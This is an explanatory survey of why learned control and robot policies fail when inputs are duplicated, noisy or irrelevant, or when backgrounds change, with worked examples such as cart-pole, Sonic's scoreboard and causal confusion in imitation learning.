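# Robustness of learned control policies to redundant inputs, noise and unseen backgrounds

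## What a control policy sees, and how its inputs can change

A learned control policy is a function that takes what a machine observes, such as joint angles or camera images, and returns the machine's next action. The function is usually a neural network, trained on experience or recorded examples. Such policies drive simulated cars, move robot arms and play video games. They can fail when someone adds a sensor, when a reading becomes noisy or when the wall behind the robot is repainted, even though the task and the physics stay the same. Robustness researchers study how large these failures are, how they arise and which designs avoid them.

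### A running example

Cart-pole swing-up is a small, standard control problem. A cart slides along a track, a pole hangs from a free hinge on the cart, and the only control is a horizontal force on the cart. The controller has to rock the cart until the pole swings up, then keep the pole balanced. In *dm_control* (2020), a collection of simulated control tasks, the problem's four state dimensions are the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. There are five observations because the controller receives the angle as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which vary smoothly as the pole rotates, whereas the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees back to zero.

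Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used a hard version of the cart-pole problem with widely varying starting positions and velocities. At each time step their policy receives the observation $[x, \dot{x}, \cos\theta, \sin\theta, \dot{\theta}]$ and outputs one number, the action. It earns a reward for keeping the cart centred ($x$ close to 0) and the pole upright ($\cos\theta$ close to 1). Each separate stream of observation is an input channel, so this policy has five. The agent is the policy plus any memory it keeps, and everything outside the agent is the environment. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in an episode. Where a task has a clear finishing condition, researchers also report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task.

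The physics fits in two equations. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) gives them for a cart of mass $m_c = 1$ kg, a pole of mass $m_p = 0.1$ kg and length $l = 0.5$ m, and a force $F$ between −10 and 10 newtons:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{F + m_p l \dot{\theta}^2 \sin\theta - m_p g \sin\theta\cos\theta}{m_c + m_p \sin^2\theta}, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{g\sin\theta - \ddot{x}\cos\theta}{l}$$

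These equations don't include sensors, so adding a second position sensor to the cart, or a poster to the wall behind it, doesn't change the motion that a given force produces. Such additions can affect performance only by changing the force the policy chooses.

### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An evolution strategy tries many random variations of the network's weights, runs complete episodes with each, and moves the weights towards the variations that scored best. Tang and Ha trained their cart-pole policies this way, with 256 candidates per generation and 16 episodes each. Imitation learning needs no reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, collects pairs of observation and action from a teacher, either a person or an existing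 policy, and trains the network to output the teacher's action.

None of these methods specifies which inputs matter. Training strengthens any dependence on the inputs that helped the policy collect reward or match the teacher. This can include a spurious correlation, which is a link between an input and good actions that holds in training but not in general.

An ordinary network also has a fixed number of input slots, each with a fixed meaning. For the cart-pole, a unit $j$ in the first layer computes

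$$h_j = \sigma(w_{j1}x + w_{j2}\dot{x} + w_{j3}\cos\theta + w_{j4}\sin\theta + w_{j5}\dot{\theta} + b_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b_j$. A sixth reading has no weight to go with it, so the network cannot run at all; Tang and Ha enter "N/A" in their results for that case. Swapping two readings is more treacherous. The network still runs and raises no error, but the weight that training fitted to the cart's position now multiplies the pole's angular velocity, and the score collapses.

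The same fault occurs outside toy problems. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a common platform for testing robot policies, decodes all camera images in one place so that every policy receives the same colour order and layout. Otherwise, a policy trained under one convention may run under another without anyone noticing. In fluid control, where the sensors are probes placed at chosen points in a flow, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) reports that a standard method typically needs a separately trained network for each arrangement of probes. One solution is to build a network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs, a property called permutation invariance. Tang and Ha built such a network, which also accepts any number of inputs.

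### One task, many ways of observing it

Let $s$ be the hidden state, $a$ the action, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of the next state and $r(s, a)$ the reward. The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ receives only an observation $o$, drawn from a distribution $O_c(o \mid s)$, where $c$ stands for the observing conditions (which sensors are fitted, how accurate they are and what is in the background). A test of input robustness changes $c$ and holds $P$ and $r$ fixed.

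*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on a simple platform game, analyzes this setting for visual changes and defines the "induced state policy".

$$\pi_c(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_c(do \mid s)$$

which is the probability of each action in state $s$, averaged over all the observations that $s$ can produce under conditions $c$. They then prove that running $\pi$ on those observations gives the same distribution of states and actions, and so the same return, as running $\pi_c$ with direct access to the state. If new wallpaper causes a camera-based cart-pole policy to push left at an angle where it used to push right, the damage is exactly what a controller with that one wrong push would do in a bare room. The result covers policies that react only to the current observation; with memory, the action depends on the history as well.

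Many robustness studies fall outside this setting. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disruptions by whether they alter the agent's observations and rewards, its actions or the environment itself. A heavier pole or a stronger wind alters the environment. The difference affects what one can fairly expect of a policy. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should admit a single policy that is optimal in every training and test condition. A change in gravity breaks this rule when the agent observes only positions and velocities at one instant, because the best action depends on the strength of gravity and the agent can't infer that strength from the observation. New wall textures don't break the rule, because the best action stays the same.

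### Splitting the hidden state into task and noise

Much of what a camera records changes regardless of what the agent does. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking beside a pond in a park. Its task depends on its position on the path, but the image also contains ducks, ripples and changing light. A duck's position now helps predict its position a moment later, whereas measurement error is independent from one instant to the next. A learner that tries to model everything predictable will therefore also model the ducks. With 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, it would face 100,000 combined states, although the task requires distinguishing only the 100 positions.

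Their model of this situation is the exogenous block Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The hidden state is a pair $z = (s, \xi)$, where $s$ is the task part and $\xi$ the noise part. The two start independently and evolve separately:

$$\mu(z) = \mu(s)\,\mu_\xi(\xi), \qquad T(z' \mid z, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\,T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

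The action $a$ appears only in the task factor, so the agent cannot influence the noise. The noise also cannot influence the task part. The word "block" refers to a further assumption that two different hidden states never produce the same observation, so some function recovers $s$ from any single observation. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) call that function the oracle encoder and write the reward as $R(s, a)$, which makes explicit that $\xi$ has no effect on it. For a cart-pole filmed in front of a television, $s$ holds the four numbers that describe the physics, and $\xi$ is the index of the current video frame, which advances by one each step whatever the cart does. As an upper reference, an experimenter can train an oracle baseline, an agent that receives only the relevant inputs, which here are the five clean readings without the picture.

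The reward condition is needed because things a policy doesn't control can still matter to its task. Other cars mostly move without regard to what one driver does, but a driving policy that ignored them would crash. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control from images with distracting backgrounds, accordingly counts vehicles and obstacles as part of the task and only the scenery as noise. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that the same problem may have several valid splits between task state and noise, and looks for one with as few task states as possible.

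Two common situations do not fit the model. Random error on a reading breaks the block assumption. A cart at 0.50 m with an error of −0.02 m and a cart at 0.46 m with an error of +0.02 m both give a reading of 0.48 m, and no function of that one reading can tell them apart. A background that moves with the agent breaks the independence of $s$ and $\xi$. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies this second situation, with observations of the form $h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$. Here $\theta$ labels a game level, and $h$ combines two sets of features that both depend on the state: those from $f$, which mean the same in every level, and those from $g_\theta$, which change from level to level. In the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, clouds slide backwards as the character runs forwards, so their position on the screen is a fair guide to progress until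 the next level, which has different clouds. A camera mounted on the cart would create the same dependence in the cart-pole, since the pattern on the wall would reveal $x$ until the pattern changed.

### Five kinds of change

If someone adds a second position sensor to the cart, the policy receives $x$ twice. The second reading is a redundant channel, meaning that it repeats task information another channel already carries. Redundant channels are common in ordinary software. In the robot-arm environment of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the "achieved goal" entry always equals the current position of the arm's tip, which is already in the state. The policy's nine inputs exclude this copy.

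An irrelevant channel, or distractor, is an input that carries no information the task needs, such as the reading from a thermometer in the room. Distractors can resemble useful signals. For example, the five readings from another cart-pole in the next room, run by a different controller, vary over time like this cart-pole's own readings but don't help balance its pole.

Channels can also appear or disappear after training. A new channel may be a duplicate or a distractor, and it is difficult to handle because the policy was trained without it. A channel may also be lost, for example if the sensor for $\dot{\theta}$ breaks. The surrounding software might then give the policy a shorter list, the last value before the failure, or a filler. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for teams of robots with unequal sensors, keeps every robot's observation at the same length and fills the missing parts with neutral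 constants, partly because extreme values could destabilise the policy.

Observation noise corrupts the values of the input channels without changing their number. A position reading $x$ becomes $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn afresh at each step, typically from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. Distractors are easily confused with observation noise because people call both "noise". In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) distinguish measurement error, which is added to existing features, from distractors, which are separate features alongside them.

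To illustrate a change of background, suppose a camera replaces the cart-pole's five sensors. Each channel is then a pixel or a small patch of the image. A single image doesn't show velocities, so such policies usually take several consecutive frames. Tang and Ha stack four in their image-based tasks. Hanging a poster behind the track changes the values in most of the channels at once, even though the cart and pole look the same.

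Adding a duplicate, a distractor or a poster removes no information about the task, so a policy that ignored it would score as well as before, and any drop is a defect of the policy. Losing a sensor or adding noise to one may make the old score unattainable for every policy, so the fair comparison is with the best policy for the degraded inputs. A policy with memory can recover some of the lost score, for instance by estimating $\dot{\theta}$ from successive angles or by averaging out errors.

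### Changes during training and changes at test time

Adding a distractor before training tests a different ability from adding it afterwards. Grooten and colleagues add their noise channels before training, so their agents can learn which inputs to ignore. Their experiment measures how well a learning algorithm selects its inputs. Tang and Ha train a cart-pole policy on five readings and add five noise channels only afterwards, which measures whether a trained policy withstands noise it never saw in training. This is a zero-shot test, meaning that the policy gets no further training after the conditions change, though it may still use memory within an episode.

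Learning well despite noise during training is little evidence that a policy will cope with changes at test time, and vice versa. A network with ten fixed inputs can learn to give five permanently noisy ones weights near zero, and still fail when those inputs become noisier or the background changes. A network that accepts any number of inputs may tolerate a few extra ones at test time, yet learn very slowly if most of its inputs are noise from the beginning. Luo and colleagues therefore run both kinds of evaluation, one with the same noise distribution in training and test and one with a different distribution at test, while keeping the task-relevant part of the input fixed. They criticise most earlier studies of the methods they examine for running only the second, and so conflating robustness with generalisation. Grooten and colleagues also run a different kind of experiment, which measures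 how quickly an agent relearns when all its inputs are shuffled at intervals during training.

The usual summary of a test under changed conditions is the generalisation gap. Write $J(\pi; C)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ over a set of conditions $C$. Then, as in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021),

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi; C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; C_{\text{test}})$$

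A policy that averages a return of 800 in front of the training wall and 500 in front of new ones has a gap of 300. The gap can also be calculated from success rates. The test walls can be of the same kind as in training or of a quite different kind, which is usually harder, so interpreting a gap requires knowing how the experimenter chose $C_{\text{test}}$. The test return should be reported with the gap, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero.

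## Redundant inputs: how a policy comes to rely on the wrong copy

Whether a policy uses a sensor or its duplicate matters only when the two disagree. If two inputs always moved together in training, nothing in the training data favored the one that would stay correct, and the policy usually relies partly on each.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the right action is $ps$, where $p$ is a fixed constant. The policy receives $s$ itself and a copy $ws$, where $w$ depends on the observing conditions. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

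$$a = k_1 s + k_2 w s$$

In training, $w = 1$, so the average squared error is proportional to $(k_1 + k_2 - p)^2$. This is zero for every pair of weights $(k_1, k_2)$ that adds up to $p$, including $(p, 0)$, $(0, p)$ and $(3p, -2p)$.

The algorithm decides which pair comes out. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Here the two slopes are identical, so both weights receive the same adjustment at every step. If they start at zero, they stay equal and stop at $k_1 = k_2 = p/2$. Under other conditions the action is therefore

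$$a = \tfrac{p}{2}(1 + w)\,s$$

If the copy fails and reads zero, $w = 0$ and the policy takes half the action it should. If someone fits the sensor backwards, $w = -1$, so the two terms cancel and the policy takes no action. The training error was zero throughout, so it could not reveal either problem.

Longer training doesn't help, because equal adjustments to the two weights preserve the difference between their random starting values. The inputs' units also matter. If the copy arrives as $cs$ instead of $s$, the slope for its weight is $c$ times as steep, and from a zero start the copy ends up supplying a share $c^2/(1+c^2)$ of the action, which is 90% for $c = 3$. Gradient descent therefore gives more influence to the input with the larger numbers, whether or not it is the more reliable one.

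What does help is variation in the copy during training. Training on both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ requires $k_1 + k_2 = p$ and $k_1 - k_2 = p$, which forces $k_2 = 0$. Training on $w = 1$ and $w = 0$ has the same effect. (Independent measurement errors on two sensors are a different matter, since averaging the readings then reduces the error and both deserve some weight.)

### Observational overfitting

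Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting. They divide an observation into a part that stays the same across levels and a part that is specific to each level. Within a single level, either part may be enough to work out the state, so the level-specific part is a redundant channel until the level changes.

Their simplest test uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the cost is quadratic. The observation and the policy are

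$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_\theta \end{bmatrix} s, \qquad a = K o$$

The matrix $W_c$ is fixed, while $W_\theta$ is drawn at random for each level $\theta$. Both preserve lengths, so neither loses any information about $s$. By default the stable part had 100 numbers and the level-specific part 1,000. Let $P_\star$ be the best controller for the state itself. The best policy over all levels is $[P_\star W_c^\top,\; 0]$, which ignores the level-specific part. With a single training level, however, every policy of the form

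$$K_\alpha = \left[\alpha P_\star W_c^\top,\;\; (1-\alpha) P_\star W_\theta^\top\right]$$

produces exactly the same actions, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The two-input example is the smallest case of this family.

Gradient descent keeps the harmful component because every update is built from the training observations, in which the two parts of the input always occur together. An update that strengthens the policy's response to one part therefore also strengthens its response to the other. Any component of the initial weights that has no effect on the policy's outputs for the training observations stays unchanged.

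Song and colleagues work this out exactly for a one-step version, where the next state is $s + a$ and the cost is half its squared length. They assume $m$ training levels whose level-specific features don't overlap. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the stable part a share $m/(m+1)$ of the correct response and each level's own features a share $1/(m+1)$. One level therefore gives half and half, as in the two-input example. For a state of dimension $n$ and $d$ extra dimensions, their expression for the expected cost on a new level simplifies to

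$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1 + \frac{nm}{d}\right)$$

With $n = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, this is 1.26 after training on one level and 0.045 after ten, compared with 5 for taking no action. Random starting weights are much worse. If they have a variance of 1, what remains of them after training on ten levels adds about 50 to the cost. This falls to about 1 only at 100 levels, when the training levels together span all 1,000 extra dimensions.

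In experiments on the full problem, which has many time steps, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of extra dimensions. The one-step theory doesn't predict this trend, since the cost above doesn't rise with $d$. Song and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the full problem because its cost surface is more complicated.

### The Sonic scoreboard

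A less artificial case in the same paper comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Policies were trained on 47 levels, with reward for moving to the right, until they reached a return of 5,000, and were then tested on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is deterministic, so in a familiar level the timer is a good guide to where the character is and which button to press next.

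To check this, the authors trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard, not the character, the ground or any enemies. It still reached 5,000 on the training levels. They then trained policies on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average test score of a small convolutional network called NatureCNN rose from 1,052 to 1,141, and that of a deeper one, IMPALA, from 1,130 to 1,250. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

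Training on the scoreboard alone shows that the scoreboard was sufficient for the training levels, but not how heavily a policy with the full image depended on it. The blackout experiment is better evidence on that question. Its effect was modest, about 10%, and test scores were still far below 5,000, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the test episodes began from various positions. Clouds and background textures also stood out in the saliency maps, and the rectangle did not cover them.

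### Do larger networks help?

Song and colleagues found that larger networks mostly overfit less, even though they have more capacity to store the quirks of each level. In the linear problem, they replaced the single matrix $K$ with a product of several matrices. The product can't represent anything that one matrix can't, yet adding or widening layers reduced the generalisation gap. The end-to-end weights were also smaller, which suggests that the extra layers steer gradient descent towards simpler solutions.

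Projected Gym applies the same construction to standard simulated control tasks. The stable projection produced 30 numbers and the level-specific one produced 100, and each policy trained on ten levels. Test performance improved substantially during training on CartPole and Swimmer but not on some of the other tasks. More layers helped on CartPole with tanh activations, and wider layers helped on Swimmer with ReLU. Stacking tanh layers also made training itself harder on some tasks, such as HalfCheetah.

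The reason may lie in how much each network can memorise. One test turned the state into images and showed the policy only the level-specific half, so that it could succeed only by memorising each level separately. When the underlying problem was linear, NatureCNN (about 600,000 parameters) could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA (about 622,000) could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA (about 823,000) could not memorise even two. The networks that memorised least generalised best when they saw the whole image.

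Network size alone does not reliably predict test performance, though. Of 16 image networks trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers had test scores of 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

A more direct approach is to disturb the unwanted correlation. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) randomly swap neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer's feature maps, only during training. The swaps weaken any rule that depends on a feature being at an exact position. They report better generalisation than with other regularisation methods on Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. Song and colleagues note that if the designer knows which inputs are level-specific, penalising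 the weights on those inputs solves the problem trivially.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In the Sonic example, the policy fails only after someone changes the level, but an imitation-learning policy can fail in an unchanged environment once it takes over control from the demonstrator.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two driving policies that learn from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. On the dashboard is a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies reproduce the recorded actions accurately. On the road, the policy with the masked image drives well and the other does not, because it brakes only when the light is already on.

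The light is an effect of braking, but the policy has learned to treat it as a cause. This did no harm in the recordings, because the light came on whenever the human driver braked. Once the policy drives, the light depends on the policy's own earlier actions. If the policy hasn't braked, the light stays off, so the policy doesn't brake. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. Its telltale sign is that the policy performs worse when given more information.

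The experiments used the simple control task MountainCar, the simulated one-legged robot Hopper and three Atari games. One group of policies received the teacher's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The comparison policies received random noise instead in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the games. All the policies predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the teacher's return. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the held-back actions better than the comparison policies but played worse.

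De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) in a realistic video game, where choosing between two policies by prediction error would have selected the one that drove worse. Adding the car's recent path to the input lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-back data from 0.989 to 0.834, but the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

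The proposed remedy searches for the inputs that matter. It first trains one network with a random subset of its inputs masked each time, so that the network can act as a policy for any subset. It then runs the network for whole episodes with different masks, fits a linear model of how each input affects the return, and keeps the best mask. On MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered most of the lost performance in tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy by comparing its behaviour with the teacher's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

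Masking works only if the useful and misleading information arrive in separate inputs. Rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture lowered the return from −137 to −145. The Atari games required first compressing each image into 30 or 50 separate numbers, which itself lowered performance somewhat. The search also requires either asking an expert further questions or running imperfect policies in the environment, and running them may be unacceptable on a real car.

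*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses neither expert queries nor rewards. It varies the starting state of the demonstrations and masks the inputs that this reveals to be misleading. On CartPole and Reacher, a simulated arm, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand.

Causal confusion can also occur without a record of past actions. *CIVIL* (2025), a method for teaching robots from images, describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. It will then succeed in every demonstrated scene but miss the cup when someone moves the bowl. The bowl's position corresponds to the copy in the two-input example.

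### Copying the previous action

Past actions are still the most common source of the problem, because a policy can often infer them from its observations. For example, a driving policy can infer from two consecutive frames whether the car is accelerating, and therefore roughly what the driver just did with the pedals.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action matches this recording at every step except the one where the driver starts to accelerate, so on the road it would never set off. Wen and colleagues expect such copying when the teacher's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs.

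One test used a small network trained to predict each action from the nine before it. Across six simulated robots, the cloned policies' actions were always easier to predict than the teacher's. The prediction error was about three times smaller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly forty times smaller for Humanoid. Some of the cloned HalfCheetah policies never got the robot moving.

The experiments hid all the velocities, so the current observation alone lacked information the policy needed. The table gives the average return with one observation, with two, and with two plus the paper's remedy.

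| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with remedy | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The extra observation helped in five of six tasks, although the gain on Hopper is well within the variation between runs. The history was therefore both useful and misleading, and discarding it would have been a poor solution.

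The remedy is to remove only the misleading information about the previous action. One network encodes the observations as a list of features, and another uses the features to choose the action. A third, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction fail. The next action is often the same as the previous one, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the next. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so removing what the two actions have in common from the features doesn't make its prediction worse. An additional penalty limits the total information in the features.

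On Hopper, the adversary without that penalty made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the teacher's actions on held-back data, but the policy's return was more than twice as high (683 against 293). Like the driving results, this strongly supports scoring imitation policies by running them. On Humanoid, the method remained far below the teacher, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with image observations.

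### Longer histories in recent robot policies

Many robot policies still use only the latest one or two camera frames, partly because of results like these. *BPP* (2026) reports that longer histories often reduce performance and that copying is only one cause, since a long sequence of images contains many other accidental patterns that a policy can learn. It therefore gives the policy only a few meaningful past frames.

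Copying may also be less common in newer designs. Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Older policies that output a single best estimate did copy: their actions were more predictable from the previous action than the teacher's were. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with successive actions linked 10 to 100 times more weakly than in the demonstrations, even though the policies received 16 time steps of history.

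Torne and colleagues therefore train the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones. This encourages it to retain the information that Wen and colleagues try to remove with an adversary. Torne and colleagues tested their method on four real-robot tasks that need memory, such as counting two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of trials on average. Policies given history but trained in the ordinary way scored close to zero on three of the four tasks, while those given history and trained with the new objective averaged 70%.

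Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question how general the problem is. They trained close to 200 policies, varying the length of history, the amount of data and the network. For each simulated task, they used half the usual number of demonstrations, the usual number and double. On lifting a block, a longer history did not reduce success at any amount of data. On two harder tasks that don't need memory, fitting a square nut on a peg and pushing a T-shaped block into place, a longer history reduced success when data was scarce, but the loss shrank as data increased.

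A transformer-based network failed badly in many cases, while a convolutional network that uses attention to read the history held up much better. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Torne and colleagues used the transformer design, which could explain their poor results for ordinary training. Agarwal and colleagues also got a real robot to count scoops of marshmallows using 92 time steps of history, 100 demonstrations and no special training objective.

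Two of the paper's tasks required the robot to move an object to the centre and later return it to where it started. When policies with long histories completed the movements, they usually returned the object to the correct side. Their failures generally came from handling the object badly. The paper's tentative explanation is ordinary overfitting, in which a policy trained on few demonstrations fits them too closely and then drifts into unfamiliar situations. When data was scarce, training one policy on a mixture of history lengths improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 on most tasks.

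This contradicts the earlier work less than it seems to. De Haan and colleagues also found that more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap, as expected if each new demonstration adds a few more moments at which copying gives the wrong answer. But some policies in the older experiments predicted held-out actions better yet performed worse, which overfitting to the demonstrations doesn't explain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

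### Leaving out the robot's own position

Most robot policies receive camera images and the robot's body state, meaning its joint angles or hand position. The body state is precise and easy to measure. It also overlaps heavily with the images, especially if the demonstrations always take place at the same table.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested what happens when that overlap no longer holds. They collected 300 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high and used them to fine-tune $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions). They then changed the table's height. The results below are successes out of 30.

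| Inputs to the policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images and body state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Same, with the height reading corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, with random error added to the height reading in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, shifting one reading to allow for the new table height, with the policy and images unchanged, eliminated the failures. When the table height is fixed, the hand's absolute height and its height above the pen give the same information, and the policy had learned to rely on the wrong one, absolute height.

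The pattern also held for other tasks and models. Moving the pen holder by 5 or 10 cm reduced success to zero with body state and to 58% without it. Two other policy architectures also failed at the new heights with body state, but succeeded in 87% and 93% of trials without it. Under training conditions, the two versions performed similarly. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, success averaged 93.8% with body state and 94.5% without it.

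More varied demonstrations helped little. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each one-centimetre step from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy with body state still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm, outside that range. In the two-input example, any variation in the copy was enough to remove its weight. A large network can fit the data in more ways than a model with two weights, and may instead fit each training height separately, much as NatureCNN memorised 30 levels.

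Removing body state worked only when the policy's outputs were movements of the hand relative to its current position. With absolute hand positions, or with joint angles, whether absolute or relative, success at new heights and locations was zero, because the correct output for the same image then differed from table to table. The cameras also had to show everything relevant to the task. According to the paper, policies that rely on images alone may be more sensitive to a change of background and may need further training after a move.

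Cameras can be redundant in the same way. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, an overhead camera added nothing the task required. With the table raised to 100 cm, the policy with the overhead camera failed every time, while the policy without it succeeded every time. The wrist cameras rise with the hand, so their view of the table stays much the same, but the overhead view changes.

Adding body state as an input can also reduce success even when conditions don't change. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without it on eight simulated tasks, in which the target object's position varied from trial to trial. Policies given only images succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 63% for policies given both inputs, and did better on every task. On six real-robot tasks, the image-only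 policies succeeded in 76 of 120 trials and the policies with both inputs in 52 of 120.

To find out where the harm occurred, they let the images-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the other policy for ten time steps at various points. The switch made almost no difference during steady movements, but it clearly reduced success when the robot had to find an object and change direction. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how quickly each input reduces the training error. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, but the gripper reading goes from one to zero. The network therefore fits the demonstrations mainly through the body state, which leaves little error for the image-processing part to learn from, so that part learns slowly. However, the body state does not include the object's location. Similarly, in the larger-units case of the two-input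 example, most of the weight goes to the input that changes most.

Their remedy keeps the body state as an input but slows the policy's learning from it when the robot is changing from one movement to another. A small auxiliary network estimates the probability of such a change at each time step in a demonstration. The higher the probability, the smaller the updates to the part of the policy that processes body state. This raised average success on the simulated tasks to 81%, compared with 73% for images alone, and the real-robot total to 99 out of 120. The gain over images alone was 9 percentage points on threading, which demands precision, and 10 on a pushing task where the target is partly hidden from the camera. Randomly masking the body state during training, a simpler and more common technique, reached only 73% in simulation.

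Octo, an open pretrained robot policy, followed the same pattern when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on four of the tasks. It averaged 83% with images alone, 73% with body state added, and 90% with body state and the adjusted training.

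## Irrelevant inputs present during training

An irrelevant input channel carries no information about the task, unlike a duplicate sensor, which misleads a policy because the information it carries is real. The right weight for an irrelevant channel is zero, and most learning algorithms would get close to that with unlimited experience. With limited experience, irrelevant channels slow learning and sometimes prevent it.

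### Why a useless channel does any harm

Suppose the right action is $ax_1$, where $x_1$ is a real reading, and the policy also receives an unrelated random number $x_2$. The policy computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The slope of half the squared error with respect to the useless weight $w_2$ is

$$(w_1 - a)\,x_1x_2 + w_2x_2^2$$

The second term always pushes $w_2$ towards zero. The first term's sign is random, because $x_1x_2$ is positive about as often as negative. It averages out over many samples, but until $w_1$ is right, it moves $w_2$ in a random direction at each update. Grooten and colleagues use this example to argue that weights on noise shrink to zero once the rest of the network is nearly right. Their argument doesn't cover how long this takes.

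A small leftover weight on one noise channel is harmless, but the errors from many channels add up. If each of $N$ independent noise channels has a variance of 1 and a leftover weight of 0.05, the action contains a random error with a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.5 for 100 channels and about 2 for 1,683, in tasks where actions often range from −1 to 1. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because a policy's errors also affect what experience it collects next.

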